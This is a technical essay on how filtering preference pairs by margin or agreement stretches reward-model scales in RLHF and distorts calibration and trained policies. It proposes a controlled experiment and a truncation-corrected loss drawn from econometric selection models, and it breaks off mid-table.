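Even the widest gaps in HH-RLHF don't guarantee a near-certain preference. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare 512 training pairs 12 times each. Among the 20 percent of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for just over half and matched the original label for 83 percent.

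### Training on parts of a dataset

An earlier study of the same dataset controlled for the amount of data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs. They sorted the pairs by this average and trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data.

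Training on either of the two lowest tenths made the reward model worse than chance, and training on either of the next two gave an accuracy of about 50 percent. The other six gave much better results, though the tenth with the largest gaps was not the best. Because the gap is signed, the lowest tenths consist mostly of pairs whose labels were contradicted by the ten models' scores, so their poor results don't show how useful close pairs are. GPT-4's judgments matched only 16 percent of the labels in the lowest group of 500 validation pairs, compared with 54 percent where the gap was near zero and 96 percent in the highest group. The tenths near zero are better evidence about close pairs, and training on a single one of them taught the model almost nothing about ranking.

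Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, selected training pairs by annotator agreement instead of reward. They took comparisons of text summaries that had more than one human vote and made four training sets of 2,000 each: one with high agreement, one with low agreement, one with a spread of agreement levels and one selected at random. On 1,267 random test comparisons, the model trained on the spread was the most accurate and the model trained on low agreement was clearly the worst.

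The choice of pairs also affected which qualities the reward tracked. Gooding and Mansoor compared the scores with expert ratings of other summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. For factual consistency, the high-agreement model reached 0.75 and the spread model 0.35. For coherence, the high-agreement model reached 0.35 and the spread model 0.54. Annotators may agree more readily about factual errors than about coherence. If so, keeping only the clear cases would change both the reward's scale and what it measures, and rescaling the scores would not correct the second change.

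A filter that ignores the labels had less effect. Shen and colleagues trained on pairs whose two responses were fairly dissimilar (cosine similarity below 0.8) and compared the results with random samples of the same size. The difference was small for models with at least a billion parameters, but a 350-million-parameter model often became more accurate.

Results for finished language models also suggest that a very strict filter can do harm. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) scores responses against a list of requirements and compares two ways of choosing pairs, by the difference in overall score and by the largest difference on any single requirement. With 20 or 40 percent of the pairs dropped, both gave almost the same results on two instruction-following benchmarks. When the 90 percent with the smallest differences were dropped, scores on both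 benchmarks fell steeply. The method of Qi and colleagues keeps only the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest implicit gaps, and it beat five other selection methods. The two kinds of gap differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but together they make it hard to argue that pairs with wide gaps are simply better data.

None of these comparisons establishes whether a forecast of 0.9 is right 90 percent of the time.

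### Confidence where people disagree

Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test, examining reward models' forecasts on pairs that people find close. They used two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained some reward models on the majority's choice and others on each annotator's label separately, and also included Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a public reward model. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher, on MultiPref pairs outside its training data.

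| Annotators' view of the pair | Skywork | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one opposed the majority's choice | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The Skywork reward model gave one response a 0.76 probability of being preferred in pairs that most annotators couldn't choose between. On such pairs, training on every label instead of only the majority label lowered the probability from 0.66 to 0.58. A drop is expected because majority voting discards dissenting votes. If people split 70/30 on a pair, the majority of three annotators will favour the more popular response 78 percent of the time, so a model trained on majority labels learns log-odds of 1.29 instead of the 0.85 that matches the split.

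When annotators actively disagreed about the winner, the models' reward gaps were about as large as when annotators agreed, even after training on every label. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small reward gap could identify these contested pairs, using AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The models trained on MultiPref scored 0.46 with majority labels and 0.44 with all labels, and Skywork scored 0.49.

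Scores like these are a problem for margin filters as well as for calibration. A developer who drops pairs with small score gaps to remove contested ones will keep contested pairs about as often as pairs people agree on. An AI judge also failed to separate the two groups, naming a winner on 74 percent of contested MultiPref pairs and 73 percent of agreed ones.

Liu and colleagues found that people agreed with 69 percent of the labels kept by a single 8-billion-parameter reward model, 72 percent of those kept by a 27-billion-parameter model, and 86 percent of those kept by the two-model agreement filter used in the study. A calibrated reward model would give the labels kept by the two-model filter an average probability of 0.86. But those labels never contradict the filtering models, so if a new model learns to imitate those models, its predicted probabilities can approach 1.

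Adding contradictions has the opposite effect. Shen and colleagues cut calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086 by randomly flipping 30 percent of training labels. At that rate, even a unanimous preference looks like a 70/30 split in training, with log-odds of 0.85. This supports the idea that the share of contradictory labels sets the reward scale. It is weaker evidence about filters, because a filter removes contradictions unevenly, while random flips add them at the same rate everywhere. Flipping labels would also have made a calibrated model underconfident. Calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so some of the remaining 0.086 may be underconfidence.

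### Calibration measurements from 2026

These experiments used older models, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. More recent reward models look better calibrated, but the published figures don't isolate the effect of filtering.

*RewardUQ* tested reward models built on the Qwen 3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on RewardBench, an earlier version of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Calibration errors were mostly below 0.1. The smaller models' forecasts clustered near 0.5, and their more confident forecasts were slightly overconfident. Comparing these errors with Shen and colleagues' 0.183 is unfair, because *RewardUQ* rejected any training settings that gave a calibration error above 0.05 on validation pairs. Those pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the limit enforces agreement with that dataset's labels, whatever process produced them.

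Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench 2, which pairs each prompt with one correct response and three incorrect ones. They converted the four rewards into probabilities of being correct and compared these with which response was actually correct. The link between calibration and accuracy was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that confidence follows quality less closely in the last two because small errors can make an answer entirely wrong.

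This tests whether confidence matches correctness, not whether σ(Δ) matches the share of people who prefer a response. The benchmark has a right answer for each prompt and no repeated human votes. Its Ties category, which has several correct responses per prompt, would have come closest to testing behaviour near the decision boundary, but Thies and colleagues excluded it because it doesn't fit the format.

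Another limitation is that calibration error measured after rescaling the rewards can't show whether the original scale was stretched. For *WildReward* (2026), which describes reward models trained on users' reactions in real conversations, the researchers used half of a benchmark's test pairs to fit a formula that converts score differences into probabilities, then measured calibration error on the other half. The formula multiplies every score difference by a fitted constant, so if a filter had doubled all the rewards, the constant would halve and the calibration error would be unchanged. This is still a reasonable way to evaluate the rescaled forecasts.

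### When the test set passes the same filter

Developers often split their data into training and test sets after filtering. Both sets then have the same distortion, so comparing them does not reveal it.

Suppose an AI judge with logistic noise rates pairs with true differences of 0.2, 1 and 3, a thousand times each, and a filter drops every rating with a margin below 2. Suppose also that the reward model learns the surviving labels perfectly.

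| True difference d | Model's forecast | Better response wins, all ratings | Better response wins, filtered ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 550 of 1,000 (0.55) | 142 of 242 (0.59) |
| 1 | 0.85 | 731 of 1,000 (0.73) | 269 of 316 (0.85) |
| 3 | 0.99 | 953 of 1,000 (0.95) | 731 of 738 (0.99) |

The model has a calibration error of zero and a ranking accuracy of 88 percent on the filtered ratings, compared with 0.065 and 74 percent on all ratings. A model that forecast 0.55, 0.73 and 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated on all ratings, but on the filtered ones it would look underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.058. A developer who used the filtered ratings to choose the better calibrated model would therefore pick the one that is worse calibrated on all ratings.

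Someone other than the developer may have done the filtering. Zhang and colleagues note that the public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which they had to restore for their study. Wang and colleagues used a validation set that GPT-4 had cleaned. Zhang and colleagues also recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use AI judges to compare language models. This makes sense for comparing general abilities, because it stops a judge from penalising a legitimate answer that some people dislike, but in a calibration test it removes the pairs on which overconfidence would show.

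Selecting test pairs by the evaluated model's own score difference Δ is much safer. It changes how many pairs fall at each value of Δ, but not how often judges choose the first response at a given Δ, so a calibrated model remains calibrated on the selected pairs. *WildReward* uses this kind of selection when it plots accuracy against the minimum score difference, together with the share of pairs that remain.

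### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have varied only the filter's threshold and then measured calibration on unfiltered pairs with repeated human labels. The margin sweep by Tsai and colleagues, from November 2026, has the closest design, but it measured win rates, and the threshold also changed the amount and composition of the data. The stronger model's response was chosen in about 30 percent of pairs at the two lowest thresholds and in 35 to 38 percent at the other three. Another of their runs used the same minimum gap of 2 as one in the sweep but had a win rate of 43.9 percent instead of 37.7, so other settings affected the win rate more than moving the threshold across its whole range did.

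The experiment is feasible with existing kinds of data. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators each rated both responses in a pair from 1 to 5. For every training pair, a researcher could pick two annotators at random, call them Ann and Ben, and always take the label from Ann's ratings. Pairs that Ann rated equally would drop out of every version. Four training sets would then differ only in how they select pairs:

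- The control set is a random sample.
- The independent-margin set keeps a pair if Ben's two ratings differ by at least the threshold, in either direction.
- The agreement set keeps a pair if Ben prefers the same response as Ann.
- The same-score set keeps a pair if Ann's own two ratings differ by at least the threshold.

The formulas from earlier sections give a prediction for each set. The figures below assume logistic noise and a threshold of 2 on the scale of that noise.

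| How people split | Control or independent margin | Agreement | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 75/25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 90/10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Each set should have as many pairs as the strictest filter leaves, and each model should train for the same number of steps, because longer training can also enlarge the rewards. The sets don't need to be huge, since Gooding and Mansoor found informative differences with 2,000 pairs each. Repeating each setting several times would show how much the results vary by chance, and raising the threshold from zero in steps would show whether the distortion grows as predicted.

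The test pairs need to come from the unfiltered data and have many more votes each than the training pairs. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating one pair's split to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 97 votes for an even pair and 35 for a 90/10 pair. Pooling similar pairs means each pair needs fewer votes. With 20 votes on each of 300 nearly even pairs, the standard error of their average split would be less than 1 point, small enough to detect an error of 4 points. Gooding and Mansoor show summary comparisons with 22 votes each, so some votes of this kind already exist.

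The results should be broken down by the size of the true difference, using half of each pair's votes to sort the pairs and the other half to measure the split. If the same votes did both, a 60/40 pair that happened to get 9 votes out of 10 would land in the group of clear pairs and make the model look too confident there.

Even a calibrated model won't match the split in every group, because it gives the same average forecast to close and clear pairs that it can't tell apart. The difference between a filtered model's forecasts and the control's in the same group is more informative. A reliability diagram, which groups pairs by forecast, should accompany it. For pairs with strong preferences, the comparison should use log-odds, because forecasting 0.997 instead of 0.98 barely changes the calibration error but adds about 2 to the reward difference.

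The independent-margin set would also help separate the two causes that the translation experiment with BLEURT could not. Its labels are unbiased, so if the model trained on it is overconfident on close pairs, the missing pairs are the likely reason. If only the agreement and same-score models are overconfident, the cause is the labels that the filter kept.

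## How a stretched reward scale changes the trained policy

Stretching the reward scale affects a language model trained on the rewards, because the size of each reward difference affects how much the model changes. It doesn't affect picking the best of several responses to a prompt, which depends only on the order of their rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for picking responses this way.

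### Reward scale and the penalty β

The language model in training, called the policy, usually pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a copy of it from before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two. For each prompt, the policy that maximises expected reward minus this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

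For any two responses, the policy's odds are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where Δ is the reward difference.

Suppose judges would split a pair of responses 55 to 45, so d = 0.2, and the reference model writes only these two responses, equally often. With logistic noise and a threshold of 2, filtering on a single noisy score multiplies the difference by about 1.8.

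| Reward model | Δ | β | Policy writes the first response | Policy writes the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.20 | 0.10 | 88% | 12% |
| Stretched | 0.36 | 0.10 | 97% | 3% |
| Stretched, β retuned | 0.36 | 0.18 | 88% | 12% |

Even the calibrated reward model gives a policy far more one-sided than the judges, because a β of 0.1 multiplies every reward difference by ten. The stretch then removes about three-quarters of the second response's remaining share. Multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that scaling the reward and β together leaves the optimal policy unchanged. As c grows, the penalty matters less. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the limit, called preference collapse, in which the policy writes only the top-scoring response and ignores minority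 preferences.

Developers often choose β by comparing the policies that several values produce, so they can correct a uniform stretch without knowing that it exists. Some training methods cancel it automatically. For example, the original form of GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which removes any stretch that is uniform within the prompt.

Retuning β can't fix a stretch that varies with the size of the reward difference. With logistic noise and a threshold of 2, the filter multiplies a difference of 0.2 by 1.76 but a difference of 3 by 1.56. Suppose a developer raises β from the intended 1 to 1.76, which corrects the stretch for the pair that differs by 0.2. For the pair that differs by 3, the policy's odds then shift by a factor of 14 instead of the intended 20.

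The stretch can also vary between prompts, and then no single β is right for all of them. Suppose an AI judge's marks have logistic noise of scale 1 on arithmetic questions and scale 4 on requests for poems. A threshold of 2 marks is then strict for arithmetic but lenient for poetry, and close pairs stretch by a factor of 1.76 for arithmetic and 1.24 for poetry. A β of 0.176 gives the intended 88/12 policy for a 55/45 arithmetic pair, but an 80/20 policy for a 55/45 pair of poems.

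### Combining, thresholding and comparing rewards

When developers add several rewards, each one's scale determines its weight in the total. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Response A beats a reference response with probability 0.9 on both properties, while response B does so with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their summed log-odds are equal, so a policy trained on the sum favours neither. If a filter with logistic noise and a threshold of 2 had distorted only the second property's reward model, B's total would be 0.51 higher than A's. With β = 1, this would multiply the policy's odds of producing B rather than A by 1.7.

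Wang, Nagpal and colleagues object to adding even calibrated rewards in this way, because a very strong result on one property can hide a poor result on another. They replace each reward with the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference. A response that wins 99.9 percent of the time then gains almost nothing over one that wins 99 percent of the time, whereas the same difference in raw rewards would shift the policy's odds by a factor of 10. The transformation also dampens scale errors above the reference, but it is nearly linear well below the reference, so a stretched scale still has almost its full effect there.

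Averaging rewards from several models raises a similar problem. Suppose one model scores response A higher by 0.5 and another scores B higher by 0.4. The average favours A. If a filter has stretched the second model's rewards by a factor of 1.8, its lead for B becomes 0.72 and the average favours B. A stretched scale therefore can't change which of several responses scores highest when there is only one reward model, but it can when several are averaged.

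Confidence thresholds also depend on accurate probabilities. A developer might send a pair to a human whenever the reward model's confidence is below 0.70. After the same logistic filter, the model reaches that confidence on pairs that judges would split 62 to 38. As a result, many pairs that should go to a human don't. Forecasts of a policy's win rate are affected too. If the reward model is calibrated, a gain in reward during training predicts how often people will prefer the new policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a reason for checking calibration. With the filtered model, a true gain of 1 would show up as 1.73, and the developer would expect a win rate of 85 percent instead of 73 percent.

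Comparing scores across prompts requires more than calibration. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and two responses to another score 1 and 0. The preference forecasts for both pairs may be perfectly calibrated, but the worse response to the first prompt scores 99 points above the better response to the second. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores, so Xu and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. This makes scores more comparable across prompts, but it also pulls a pair of excellent responses and a pair of poor ones towards the same average.

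### When the policy carries the reward

In DPO, the implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. If training fits the labels exactly, the policy's odds for a pair equal the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{L/\beta}$, where L is the retained log-odds, which replaces Δ in the earlier formula. The filter's distortion therefore directly changes the policy, and correcting the scale requires retraining with a different β.

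If the filter leaves no reversals, L is infinite and so is L/β, so no value of β can correct the stretch. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that DPO can lose its effective KL penalty when preferences are deterministic. Filtering makes this more likely. Suppose a model can't distinguish 50 pairs that each have a true difference of 3. Unfiltered labels would contain no reversals 9 percent of the time. After a filter with logistic noise and a threshold of 2, 50 surviving labels would contain none 63 percent of the time. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) makes the related argument that, on factual questions, DPO can keep widening the gap between answers without the model learning any new facts.

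The best β seems to depend on how different the paired responses are. Wu, Xie and colleagues (*β-DPO*, 2024) trained Pythia models on HH-RLHF and on a version in which a small language model had written the rejected responses, which widened the gap between paired responses. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42 to 33 percent on the original pairs but improved it on the wide-gap pairs. A stretched scale would produce this pattern, since a larger β offsets larger log-odds. But the second dataset's rejected responses also differed in kind, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

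Wu and colleagues then made β rise with the implicit reward gap. They set it per batch because setting it per pair made training unstable. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that implicit gaps don't always reflect the quality of a pair. Filtering adds to this problem because it may stretch the gaps that set β.

### Repeated rounds of selection

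Many pipelines run in rounds, with the latest model scoring the pairs that will train the next one. Suppose judges would split a pair 55 to 45, and one round of filtering has raised the model's forecast for the favored response to 0.59. If the next round uses that model's scores, with fresh logistic noise, to label pairs and filter them at the same threshold of 2, the forecast rises to 0.65. It reaches 0.75 and then 0.87 in the two rounds after that. Without the added noise, the labels would never contradict the model's scores, and the rewards could grow faster. If people label the pairs in every round and the model only chooses which pairs they see, the labels stay accurate and only coverage is reduced.

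Iterative DPO can add a second kind of compounding, because each round's policy often becomes the next round's reference model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that this passes on one round's errors and may amplify them. The algebra supports this concern, because three rounds that each fit the same log-odds for a pair have the effect of one round with a third of the β. With d = 0.2, β = 0.1 and even odds at the start, three rounds would take the policy's odds to about 400 to 1 with accurate labels and about 49,000 to 1 with labels stretched by a factor of 1.8.

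Experiments give mixed results. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) had language models score five of their own responses to each prompt, then trained the models with DPO on the best and worst of the five. The table gives the models' average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge tests.

| Model and source of labels | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, its own scores | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
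| Llama-2, outside labels | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3, its own scores | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

Wang, He and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfident labels on responses of similar quality. The outside labels came from a separate reward model, with help from the tests' own answers, so the second row shows that repetition alone isn't harmful. But a stretched scale can't fully explain Llama-2's decline. With Llama-3, successive versions ranked the same responses in nearly unrelated orders, and stretching alone wouldn't have changed the order. When the researchers gave less weight to labels on which successive versions disagreed, Llama-2 finished at 50.5 percent.

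In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B on 175,000 labelled pairs and had it label the rest of the dataset. Each round added the pairs on which the model's confidence was at least 0.8, with its own labels. After three rounds, accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 52 to 63 percent and the calibration curve was closer to the diagonal. But the model started out underconfident, so stretching the reward scale would have moved its forecasts in the right direction. The original labelled pairs also stayed in the training data throughout, which would have limited any drift. The result doesn't show what happens to a model that is already overconfident.

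*Self Training with Ensemble of Teacher Models* (2021) found the opposite for ordinary classifiers, whose calibration error increased with each round of training on self-labelled data. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, describes how a model trained on its own mistake can become more confident in it, which makes the mistake more likely to pass the next confidence threshold. Xu and colleagues interrupt this process by using human-labelled pairs to refit the link between scores and probabilities during training.

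For ranking, self-training may be safer when the paired responses have a wide reward gap. *West-of-N* (2024) reports that a reward model got worse when trained on its own labels for random pairs, but improved when trained on the best and worst of N responses. The distortion can compound in theory, but there is little evidence that it does so in reward models. These reward-model and language-model experiments don't track predictions for close pairs across rounds and compare them with outside votes.

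### Policy quality as the test

Many developers would reply that users talk to the policy and never see the reward model's probabilities. On this view, a filter is good if it produces a better policy, and filters often do, as Lin and colleagues' win rates suggest. Some successful methods even stretch the reward scale on purpose. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, replace the usual loss with

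$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-\gamma)$$

and set a larger target margin γ for pairs that already have a wide gap. They report an average improvement of 4.4 percent on chat benchmarks. For a pair with conflicting labels, a fixed γ of 1 multiplies small learned differences by about 1.9 and adds about 1 to large ones, which is much like the effect of a filter.

Wider reward gaps can also speed up training. Razin and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy by following the slope of expected reward, improve it very slowly when its likely responses all get similar rewards. They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, treating another model's scores as the true reward. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave responses similar rewards. Over a few passes through the data, training with it raised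 the true reward more slowly than training with several models that ranked only about 60 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly.

The results from Razin and colleagues are good evidence that ranking accuracy isn't enough, but not that a stretched scale helps. Multiplying all rewards by 1.8 multiplies their variance by 3.24, but the study put every reward model on a common scale before comparing them, so a uniform stretch would have made no difference. The reward models with more variance had trained on more pairs of the policy's own responses. When policy training ran longer, the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell, because the policy had learned to exploit their errors.

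Wide-gap pairs may also help because their chosen responses are good, which seems to matter more than a wide gap as long as the two responses' rewards aren't too close. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best pairing had a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean reward and a rejected response two below it, and its win rate was 48.2 percent. Moving the rejected response up to the mean halved the gap but lowered the win rate only to 47.8 percent. Moving the chosen response down to the mean instead halved the gap too, but lowered the win rate to 38.8 percent.

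Policy quality is a reasonable test when a developer has one reward model and can retune β. The result depends on how quality is measured, though, and win rates change little when a policy loses minority preferences. In the example with a 55/45 pair, if a comparison between identical responses counts as half a win, the policy trained on calibrated rewards has a win rate of 51.9 percent against the reference model, and the policy trained on stretched rewards has 52.4 percent. A policy that never wrote the second response would have the highest win rate, 52.5 percent, although 45 percent of judges prefer that response.

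A reward scale that suits one policy can be wrong for another, even if the reward model and the judges stay the same. *InfAlign* (2024) shows that the best transformation of a reward depends on the reference model and on how developers will use the finished policy, for example whether they will sample one response or pick the best of several.

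## Truncated regression and a likelihood that accounts for the filter

Econometricians correct for selection on the outcome by changing the likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the data. They divide the likelihood of each case by the probability that the case would pass the filter. When one noisy score sets both the label and the margin, the same correction is a small change to the reward model's loss. It removes the distortion completely if its assumptions hold, but can make calibration worse if they don't.

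### The New Jersey income experiment

James Tobin's 1958 study of household spending on durable goods included many households that bought nothing in a given year. Their records showed zero whether they had nearly bought a car or had never considered it. This is censoring, because Tobin still knew these households' incomes. His method, now called Tobit, uses the probability of a zero for those households and an ordinary regression for the rest.

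The New Jersey income maintenance experiment of the late 1960s, which tested guaranteed incomes for poor families, had a harder problem because its organisers removed every family that had earned more than one and a half times the poverty line in the year before. Economists then used the data to study how education affects earnings. In *The Evaluation of Results from Truncated Samples*, Hausman and Wise (1976) compare this exclusion, called truncation, to a measuring device that records nothing for values above its limit, whereas Tobin's device would have recorded the limit itself. They also treat truncation in *Social Experimentation, Truncated Distributions, and Efficient Estimation* (1977).

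Suppose a sample includes only men who earn less than a certain limit. Among men whose education predicts earnings exactly at the limit, only those who earn less than predicted are included, and their average shortfall is 0.8 standard deviations. Men with predicted earnings two standard deviations below the limit are almost always included, and they earn only 0.06 standard deviations less than predicted on average. An ordinary regression therefore underestimates how much education raises earnings. Hausman and Wise found that the ordinary estimates were strongly biased towards zero.

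Their correction divides the probability density of each man's earnings by the probability that he would have been under the limit:

$$\text{likelihood}=\frac{f(\text{earnings}\mid\text{education, etc.})}{P(\text{earnings}\le\text{limit}\mid\text{education, etc.})}$$

The limit varied with family size and other family income, but the researchers knew it for each man, so this causes no difficulty. With this correction and data on 276 men, an extra year of education raised earnings by about 3.4 percent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

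Hausman and Wise also considered using only earnings from after the selection, when no limit applied. This would hardly have helped, because about 86 percent of the unexplained variation in earnings was permanent, so a man whose earnings were low for his education in the selection year tended to have low earnings later too. The same problem arises when a developer filters pairs with an AI judge and then uses the same judge to rate the surviving pairs again. The new ratings don't carry over the random error of the first run, but they still contain any error that the judge makes every time.

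### Dropping the middle instead of the top

An income limit flattens slopes and a margin filter steepens them. One formula covers both cases. Goldberger (1981), in *Linear regression after selection*, considers an outcome and features that are jointly normal, with selection that depends only on the outcome. Let b be the slope in the whole population and b* the slope after selection. Let k be the outcome's variance after selection divided by its variance before, and ρ² the share of the original variance that the features explain. Then

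$$\frac{b^*}{b}=\frac{k}{1+\rho^2(k-1)}$$

With one feature, the formula follows from the slope being the covariance between feature and outcome divided by the feature's variance. Selection multiplies the covariance by k and the variance by 1 + ρ²(k − 1), which is closer to 1 than k is because the feature is only partly related to the outcome. With several features, every slope changes by the same factor.

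For ρ² = 0.25, the results are as follows.

| Selection | k | Slope after selection ÷ true slope |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the top 29% of outcomes | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Keep everything | 1 | 1.00 |
| Drop the middle 55% of outcomes | 2 | 1.60 |

Cutting off one end of the distribution reduces the variance, so the slope falls. Dropping the middle leaves only outcomes far from the average, so the variance and the slope rise. The rise is limited, because the ratio approaches 1/ρ², or 4 in this example, as k grows. If the features explain the outcome perfectly, there is no noise to select on, so the ratio is always 1 and the slope is unbiased.

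In the earlier example, half of the margin's variance was noise and the threshold of 2 was one standard deviation of the margin. That gives k = 2.5, so a model trained to predict the margin would overstate every slope by 43 percent, even if its features captured the true differences perfectly.

Goldberger's formula applies to a model that predicts the size of the margin, while a reward model is normally trained only on which response won. The formula also gives one factor for all pairs, but the distortion from a margin filter usually varies with the reward difference. So the formula explains the direction of the error, but a developer couldn't use it to correct a reward model's forecasts.

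### Extreme groups in psychology

Psychologists also drop the middle of their data, often by comparing the top and bottom quarters on a test. In *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) quote a critic who called the practice "a favorite dodge of lazy researchers", and they trace it to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 compared the 5 most intelligent and 6 least intelligent children in a class of 32.

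Preacher and colleagues found in simulations that dropping the middle of a variable's range inflates correlations, especially moderate ones. For normal data with a correlation of 0.50, doubling the variance of one variable this way raises the correlation to 0.63. The correlation rises by the same amount whichever variable the researcher selects on, but the effect on the slope depends on which one it is. Psychologists usually select on the predictor, which leaves the slope unchanged if the relationship is linear, so Preacher and colleagues suggest reporting raw slopes instead of correlations. A margin filter that ignores the labels is like selecting on the predictor. If the score used for filtering also sets the label, the filter selects on the outcome and inflates the slope too.

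Two of their other points apply to margin filters. The first is about statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Testing a hundred people from the extremes gives more power than testing a hundred from the full range. But this advantage disappears if the researcher has already tested everyone and then throws away the middle. A developer who has paid for ratings on every pair and then filters by margin is in the same position.

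Preacher and colleagues' calculations for a typical 15-item questionnaire don't support the belief that middling scores are less reliable than extreme ones. Reliability was 0.42 for the middle half of people and 0.35 for each outer quarter. The two outer quarters combined had a reliability of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for everyone, because combining them increases the spread of true scores. This doesn't make any individual score more accurate. A filtered preference dataset can look more reliable for the same reason. Developers still have more reason than psychologists to distrust middling scores, because errors reverse close pairs most easily.

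### Writing the filter into the loss

The econometric model closest to a margin filter is Richard Rosett's friction model, published in 1959. Because trading has a cost, an investor buys or sells only after a large change in an asset's yield. The data then contain purchases, sales and many cases where holdings don't change. Deleting the cases without a trade leaves the same pattern as a margin filter. If the data also record only the direction of each trade, the result is an ordered response (sell, hold or buy) with its middle category missing. With logistic noise, the probabilities are those of the Rao–Kupper model of ties.

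The correction for the missing category works as it did in New Jersey. Let Δ be the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. With logistic noise, the chosen response wins by at least τ with probability σ(Δ − τ), and the rejected response would have won by at least τ with probability σ(−Δ − τ). The pair survives if either happens, so the corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\tau}=-\log\frac{\sigma(\Delta-\tau)}{\sigma(\Delta-\tau)+\sigma(-\Delta-\tau)}$$

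At τ = 0 the denominator is 1 and the loss is the ordinary −log σ(Δ). For any τ it equals −log σ(L(Δ)), where L is the function derived earlier that maps a true difference to its log-odds among retained pairs. During training, the reward difference goes through the same distortion that the filter applied to the labels. After training, the developer leaves out L and uses σ(Δ) as the forecast.

A pair with a true difference of d = 1 and a threshold of 2 can be used to check this. Out of 1,000 judgements, 269 wins and 47 losses survive, so the first response wins 85 percent of the surviving labels. The ordinary loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.85, at a Δ of about 1.7. The corrected loss is lowest at the true difference, Δ = 1, where the predicted share of wins among surviving labels is σ(−1)/(σ(−1) + σ(−3)) = 0.269/(0.269 + 0.047) = 0.85, the same as the observed share. The forecast is then σ(1)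 = 0.73. At a Δ of 1.7, the predicted share would be 95 percent.

The numerator alone looks like the target-margin loss that Sun, Wu and colleagues use, −log σ(Δ − γ). That loss stretches the reward scale because it pushes every chosen response to lead by γ. The corrected loss shrinks the scale back, but only because its denominator accounts for the filter having removed pairs without a large lead.

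### How much information survives

Even a perfect correction cannot recover the dropped judgements. Fisher information is the standard measure of the information that remains, and it determines how precisely a large sample can estimate Δ. The table shows how many unfiltered labels would give the same precision as 1,000 judgements after filtering with τ = 2 and correction.

| True difference d | Surviving labels | Equivalent number of unfiltered labels |
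|---|---|---|
| 0 | 238 | 740 |
| 1 | 316 | 580 |
| 3 | 738 | 230 |

For an evenly matched pair, each surviving label carries about three times as much information about d as an ordinary label. A small change in d shifts the log-odds of the surviving labels 1.76 times as much as it shifts the log-odds of all labels, and information grows with the square of that factor. An extreme-groups design similarly gains power per person, but in both cases it would have been better to keep all the data.

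When preferences are strong, the filter keeps most judgements but removes most of the information about the reward difference. The correction still removes the bias for these pairs, but at d = 3 the standard error is about twice what it would have been without the filter, because the estimate depends heavily on the few reversals and the filter removes most of them.

### What the correction assumes about the noise

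These figures assume that the noise is exactly logistic. If it isn't, the corrected loss corrects by the wrong amount. The next table uses the noise shapes from earlier and a threshold of 2. It shows the slope at the decision boundary, where a slope of 1 means that forecasts for close pairs are correct.

| Actual noise | Slope with the ordinary loss | Slope with the logistic correction |
|---|---|---|
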